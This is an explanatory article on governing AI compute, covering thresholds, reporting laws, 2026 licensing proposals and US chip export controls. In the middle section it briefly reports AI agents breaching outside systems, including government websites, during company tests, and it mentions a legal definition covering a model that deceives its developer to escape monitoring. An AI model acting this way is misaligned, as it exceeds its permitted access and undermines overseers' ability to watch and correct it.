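# Controlling AI compute, from transparency reporting to disabling clusters by force

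## Compute, clusters and the range of possible controls

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and connect with fast networks. The most capable AI systems need so much compute that many governments and researchers see it as a way for a state to monitor, slow or stop AI development. Their proposals, and a growing body of law, are called compute governance. They range from requirements to report large data centres, through export controls and remote off-switches, to sabotage and military strikes.

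### Chips, clusters and training runs

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives of them. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips also suit AI because they carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts commonly convert the capacity of different chips, such as Google's in-house designs, into "H100-equivalents", named after the H100 from the US chip designer Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

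A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task, usually in one data centre. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by compute was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest by electrical power was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Operators often split a site's machines among many users and jobs, so a giant site does not imply a giant training run.

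A training run produces an AI model. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and chips repeatedly pass data through it, making small changes to the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference, and one copy needs far less hardware than training did. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) with the single cluster of only a few GPUs needed to run it. This gap is the main reason most proposals target training.

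### How much compute a training run takes

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Analysts measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). When they know the hardware, one multiplication links the two:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without sparsity the speed halves, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet (2024), which leaves about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

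At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. At the same utilisation, a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

Electricity use scales in the same way. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts before cooling, and 1,000 chips need about 1.3 megawatts.

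Lawmakers have used such totals as compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model to exceed the US threshold was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers a few companies at first and many more within a few years, unless regulators keep raising it.

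### Four properties that make compute governable

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). They compared compute with the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the trained model itself, and rated each on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
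|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Clusters used for frontier training can be detected because they are so large. They need thousands of chips in a building with industrial cooling and a large power supply, and the owner usually needs permits for the building and the grid connection. Epoch AI compiles its public list of sites from satellite images, permit filings and company announcements, although it has more trouble with sites below about 100 megawatts.

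Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is running one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. A published algorithm has neither feature, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

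Compute is also easy to quantify. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team.

The concentrated supply chain supports the other three properties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch firm ASML is still the only company that makes them, Gizmodo reports. A government that can monitor the output of a few factories knows how many new chips it has to track. For this reason, Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

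The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the work.

A more serious limit is that the argument covers only capabilities that need a lot of compute, and there are fewer of these as algorithms improve. In the estimates that Barnett collects, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At those rates, 1,000 H100s could match today's 100,000-chip run from the example above in a little over four years at the slow end, or about 14 months at the fast end. Some specialised systems already use less compute than any plausible threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes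 of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, which the 1,000-chip cluster could perform in less than three days.

Capability can also grow after training, when a model reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds still work as a first screen but are not enough to regulate AI on their own. The four properties therefore give a government good control over the largest training runs of the next few years, but much less over everything else.

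### The controls in order of force

The list below runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most forceful. The order isn't exact because a strict licence can be more restrictive than a loose export rule.

1. Reporting: developers or owners of large clusters tell a government what they have or what they are training. US Executive Order 14110 imposed such a duty in October 2023, and a new administration revoked it in January 2025.
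2. Registration: an authority keeps a register of chips or clusters and records who owns them as they change hands. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version.
3. Permission to train: a developer needs approval before it starts a run above a compute threshold. One model, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, has cloud providers confirm that the developer has notified the authorities before they grant access to the machines.
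4. Export control: a state forbids or licenses the sale of advanced chips, or of the equipment that makes them, to certain countries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces the US restrictions on AI chip sales to China to October 2022.
5. Cloud customer checks: a know-your-customer rule obliges cloud providers to establish who rents their compute and, in some versions, for what. The weak point, Ansari notes, is a customer who splits a job among several providers.
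6. Location verification: a manufacturer or government checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. The obvious use is to catch smuggling.
7. Off-switch: someone other than the owner can stop a chip from working. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny security blocks inside the chip each count down a licensed allowance of computation, but nobody has built a functional prototype.
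8. Sabotage: a state damages or disrupts a rival's cluster, for example by cyberattack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how countries could set up such capabilities in a coordinated way.
9. Kinetic strike: a state attacks a cluster physically, for example with drones or missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a state might be able to show in advance that its strikes would hit only data centres, not population centres.

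Proposals usually combine several controls. The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines export and production controls with a global registry and customer checks, so it covers manufacture, distribution and use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) pairs export controls with security features in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds workload monitoring, so that an authority can restrict inference as well as training.

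These controls are bundled because they depend on each other. A ban on large training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the large clusters are, and a register of clusters is unreliable if owners can move chips undetected. Barnett goes further and argues that a state needs largely the same machinery to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. Barnett sees this as an advantage, because modest steps now keep stronger ones possible later. But a company or foreign government that would accept transparency and fears a shutdown could see it as a reason to refuse the first step.

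### Consent, reciprocity and reversibility

Comparing measures this different requires common criteria, and the degree of force is a poor criterion on its own. The comparisons below rely mainly on three tests.

A measure has consent if the party whose compute it controls has agreed to it, through a treaty, a contract or the law of its own state. An airline passenger who shows a passport at the gate has consented in this sense. The check comes with the ticket and with the law, and the passenger need not enjoy it. (The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites airline passenger lists and banks' identity checks as precedents for making cloud providers verify their customers.)

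A control is reciprocal if the party that imposes it accepts the same control on itself. Two neighbours who both promise to turn their music off at eleven have a reciprocal rule, but a landlord who bans tenants' pets while keeping a dog in the same building does not.

A measure is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state at bearable cost and delay when the measure turns out to be a mistake. A bank that blocks the wrong card can unblock it the same afternoon. Demolishing the wrong house is irreversible because the city can compensate the owner but can't give the house back. Delay matters because if a card stays blocked for a year, most of the harm is done before it works again.

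A measure can meet some of the tests of reversibility, consent and reciprocity without meeting all three. A parent who confiscates a teenager's phone for a week takes a fully reversible step without consent or reciprocity. A duel that two people agree to is consensual and reciprocal, but its result can't be undone.

### Between defensive hardening and pivotal acts

Defensive hardening, one of two further ideas at the outer edges of the debate, means making potential victims harder to harm without taking away anyone's ability to act. Examples include a hospital patching its software and a city stocking vaccines.

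A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one AI project, that changes the world enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. The usual example is using an AI system to burn all the world's GPUs.

Compute control seems to lie somewhere between hardening, such as stockpiling vaccines, and a pivotal act. Unlike a vaccine stockpile, it mostly works by taking something away, since a developer who cannot get chips, or permission to use them, cannot train. Unlike a pivotal act, it is usually partial and continuous, and it depends on many parties, including ministries, chipmakers, cloud companies and inspectors, any of which can stop cooperating. It can also serve hardening directly, as when a government steers compute towards research on defence against the misuse of AI, one of the uses that Heim and colleagues suggest. But the possible controls vary widely. A duty to report a cluster's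 address takes almost nothing from its owner, while a state that destroyed every large cluster except its own would have done something very hard to distinguish from a pivotal act.

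## The case for reporting and registration and no more

The mildest position in this debate is that a government should learn who is training the largest models, and should restrict nobody until it has evidence of harm. Supporters argue that only a few companies know what an unreleased frontier model can do, and that a legislature that writes restrictions before it understands the danger may well ban the wrong thing. Reporting would burden developers less than restrictions. It would add little to the cost of a training run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the government could drop the requirement if it proved useless.

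California turned to reporting requirements after a stricter bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under the motto "trust but verify". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

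### What the reporting rules require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models, presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same filing that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the model goes on a public list. Its provider must then test it, reduce any systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

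These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Which incidents a provider must report depends partly on how the law is interpreted. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* favours a reading based on the law's purpose, and notes that the official guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as incidents.

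At 40% utilisation, a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six hours. A provider that waited until it crossed the threshold, and then had two weeks to notify, could therefore file after the run had ended. The useful part of the duty is the requirement to notify once a provider learns that a run will cross the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect providers to estimate a run's compute before they start it.

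US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered hardware as well as models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A company that acquired a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

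The order defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, which at normal utilisation take a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for models. The two thresholds therefore covered roughly the same projects, with the developer reporting under one and the owner of the machines under the other.

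The reports informed the government but had no other consequence. The Commerce Department proposed detailed quarterly filings in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. Ansari still counts the scheme as a demonstration that governments can administer compute reporting, but concedes that nobody tested the reports against a company that wanted to hide something. Even the claim about administration seems generous, because the department never finished the rule.

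California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require developers to get official approval.

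New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the filings. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, so the act comes closest of the four rules to a register of developers.

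The definitions in both state laws leave gaps. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both limit "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, and their definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt as a result, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury. Neither law covers clusters, so they replace only the part of the revoked order that covered models.

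All these rules also depend on developers being honest. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics think even reporting and registration are misdirected. Hooker (2024) made the first full case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing mainly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and more computation at the time of use can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

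One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that far smaller models soon outperformed, among them Meta's Llama 3 8B. A standard approximation allows a comparison of the compute behind them:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Falcon had 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B had 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B was the better model despite using about a fifth of the compute, so a regulator who ranked the two by FLOP would have been more worried about the weaker model.

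Thresholds also become outdated in two ways. According to figures Ansari cites, training compute for frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers ordinary models. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold exempts the ordinary models, but it also exempts more of the capable small ones.

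Legislators have only partly dealt with this. The EU's Commission can change its number, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Anthropic's own proposals of June 2026 include a review at least once a year and an eventual move from compute to capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Neither change stops a developer from staying under a threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. (Export rules use a different measure, total processing performance, and draft treaties propose training thresholds of their own.)

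In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object more broadly to limiting who can build or hold powerful models, which they call nonproliferation. They think it is hard to enforce, because the cost of building a given model keeps falling, and that it concentrates power in the few companies that remain. They also think it leaves society dependent on a few systems with the same flaws and can deny defenders the tools they need. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think most protection has to happen where people use it. A bank, for example, can defend itself against AI-written phishing emails without any control over the model that wrote them.

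Narayanan and Kapoor favour better information about how AI is used and how it fails, and they don't oppose reporting as such. But their argument counts against a register built around training runs, which draws officials' attention to the wrong stage and gives them a ready list of companies to license later.

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main reply in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not by itself decide what a developer must do, but they defend it as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities, and outsiders can in principle check the figure. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, the filter also excludes almost all small companies and university groups.

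A compute threshold works well for reporting. If it catches a harmless model, a rich company does some unnecessary paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the government still knows as much as it would have without the rule. Both mistakes are much more serious when the government uses the same threshold to decide who may train models.

### Whether reporting achieves anything without a power to act

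Other critics accept the filter but doubt that it is useful on its own, because an official who reads about a dangerous training run but can't stop it has gained only a warning. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, compares the situation to social media, where Congress in effect left companies to regulate themselves. He wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company rather than rely on companies to volunteer.

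Events in the US in September 2026 offer some evidence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month.

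Information quickly changed the companies' behaviour, although a researcher's viral resignation and a widely read essay by Anthropic's chief executive also played a part. But the companies chose their own response. The accord was voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Florida made the clearest attempt at compulsion when it tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The effect of reporting therefore depends on what companies are willing to do and on whether another law gives a state or a court a way to act.

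The demand for proof of harm is the weakest part of the position. It makes sense for ordinary products, because a regulator can act after a faulty toaster has caused a few fires and before it causes a thousand. With a catastrophic risk, the first proof of harm could be the catastrophe itself. Defenders of reporting can fix this by accepting evidence of danger instead, such as failed safety tests and near misses, and by making companies report that too. They would then have to say what regulators should do when they receive such evidence. The EU keeps the power to order a model withdrawn from the market, but that does little about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

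### The proposals of 2026 to add permission

By the end of 2026, several American proposals went beyond reporting. The most prominent came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable."

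According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, two of the five principles would amount to something close to a licence to train. Under the testing principle, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Under the pacing principle, a qualified agency would hold back models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards. In September Amodei also considered capping the compute used for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits, but their proposal included no government role or means of enforcement.

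*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills or drafts that members of Congress had under discussion in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test models | Status in early December 2026 |
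|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Releases and internal training runs | Agencies, or third parties that they license | Outline in an essay |
| MONITOR Act | Any release of an advanced model without prior approval | Independent organisations | Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and growth beyond set bounds | Government evaluators inside companies | House discussion draft with one Republican backer |
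| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | House bill from Lori Trahan |

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. It would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Compute is one such input, so the draft would permit the kind of cap that Amodei has moved away from. The regulator could also require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. Emergency halt orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will have grown eightfold by then.

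Under a weaker bill, companies that build the most powerful AI systems would have to be technically able to slow, pause or switch off those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would not give anyone else a veto over training.

Earlier federal drafts included an override of state laws, which the December proposals drop. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer of 2026, could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" for that reason. In September, Senate negotiators were still pairing an override with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate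 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This matters to anyone who favours reporting and no more, because such a law could have replaced working disclosure rules with a permission system that nobody had yet built.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and its rivals can't. Karpf (2026), writing from the opposite political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but has a related worry. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

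Anthropic's record gives the charge some support. The company circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in October 2026, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and a victory for the company's business interests. But being too weak is a different fault from shutting out competitors. A power to block frontier training would first constrain the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Laws with a revenue cut-off of $500 million also exempt most potential challengers from the heaviest duties, although startups dispute that such cut-offs spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. The charge is more convincing as a warning about who writes the tests than as an objection to testing.

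### When a filing becomes an application

Adding a single clause can turn a reporting requirement into a permit requirement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme that starts with a filing. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and sends an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. A further clause forbids the developer to use a checkpoint for anything but safety testing until a fixed number of days after the filing. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90, and the auditor could end it early for a named checkpoint in an emergency.

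Under a reporting rule, a developer files and carries on, so a slow official doesn't delay it. If the developer needs permission, it has to wait, and an understaffed office either slows the whole industry or approves everything to clear the queue and so restrains no one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal gate on releases, which would bind developers only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. A fixed waiting period like annawang's avoids the queue, but it also lets a dangerous model through when the time is up unless somebody has the power to extend it.

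The proposed waits vary widely. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei suggests that legislation require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have floated a rule that only AI systems at least nine months old may assist AI research. For comparison, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

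An official also can't undo a delay. If a report was unnecessary, the developer has lost some staff time and perhaps some confidentiality. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that even the audits in an earlier federal draft could expose trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If a refusal was unnecessary, the developer may have lost its lead, possibly to a foreign rival. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. That is plausible, but the gap between the two countries could change even if both slowed down.

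A permit also requires a test that officials can apply when they decide whether to grant it. They can examine a model before its release, but before training they have only the planned compute or a forecast of what the run will produce. Capability thresholds answer much of Hooker's criticism, but officials can't use them to decide whether a run should begin, only to stop it partway if a checkpoint scores too high. A legislature that wants to require permits for training must therefore choose between a crude measure available in advance and a better one available only after training has begun. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has yet defined how pacing would work and warns that, unless someone does, policymakers will hastily adopt a flawed version.

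Frontier developers in the US may already need some form of permission in practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If so, the choice is more about whether the rules are written or informal than about whether developers need permission. According to Parekh, Amodei's essay asks for a defined administrative process to avoid what it calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

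Finally, requiring permission gives developers more reason to understate their compute. A company gains little by lying on a filing that has few consequences. If the reported figure can stop a training run worth billions of dollars, however, the company has a strong reason to stay just under the threshold, split the run among several providers or label part of it as something else. A register can rely on self-reported figures, but a licensing system needs a way to check them, through on-site inspectors or instruments on the hardware.

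## The case for denying chips and cloud access to rivals

A government's licensing rules for AI training bind only developers under its jurisdiction. A Chinese company can start a training run without US permission, but it needs chips, and US companies design most of the best ones. Supporters of export controls conclude that the US and its allies should keep advanced compute away from rival states, above all China, for as long as they can.

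### Why supporters want to keep the gap

Supporters of these restrictions begin with what a hostile government could do with more compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists examples in its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), including designing weapons of mass destruction, coordinating cyber-espionage and spreading disinformation. Supporters argue that a country that refuses to sell a rival missiles should not sell it the machines that could help design them.

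Denial also seems practical, because China can't yet make enough good chips of its own. Even if Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produced a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Epoch AI traces the shortfall partly to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, after Chinese factories expand. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte of memory, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach nine by 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would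 reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chip sales to China could close much of the gap in computing power that Chinese factories can't. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the US exported three million H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that Chinese companies held about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so such sales would roughly quadruple their stock.

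A wide compute gap also lets the US adopt safety rules at home with less risk to its lead. If US developers must wait 60 or 90 days while somebody tests their models, a rival with a tenth of their compute will find it much harder to catch up in that time than one with similar compute. People who want a permit system for American companies therefore have a reason to support export controls, even if they care little about military competition.

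### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and computers that contain them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not settle on a replacement, according to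 the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as Pillsbury, another law firm, recounts. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but now considers each application on its merits if the chip stays under set limits for memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power.

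Other buyers still faced the old controls. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence, despite the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. This applied even if a Chinese company took delivery in Malaysia, although it could rent the same chips from a data centre there.

### How the remote-access rule works

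Renting was legal because BIS did not define it as an export. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export law does not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, keeps much of that position and instead attaches a condition to the chips.

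Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that serves, above a certain volume, companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

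The volume is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a small cluster, drawing about one megawatt before cooling, with less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation it would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A government worried only about frontier training could have set the limit a hundred times higher, but BIS also wants to keep Chinese companies from running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

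The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two such sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

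The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Dubai buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses those customers two years later and offers 2,000 of the chips to a company from Shenzhen. The original export was lawful, but the data centre now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the exporter. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

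A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building a US chip into a foreign server. Many US export rules ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product, but this one applies however small the share.

BIS made one large exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These need no licence under the new provision because BIS does not see the same threat in them. It will review licence applications for everything else case by case.

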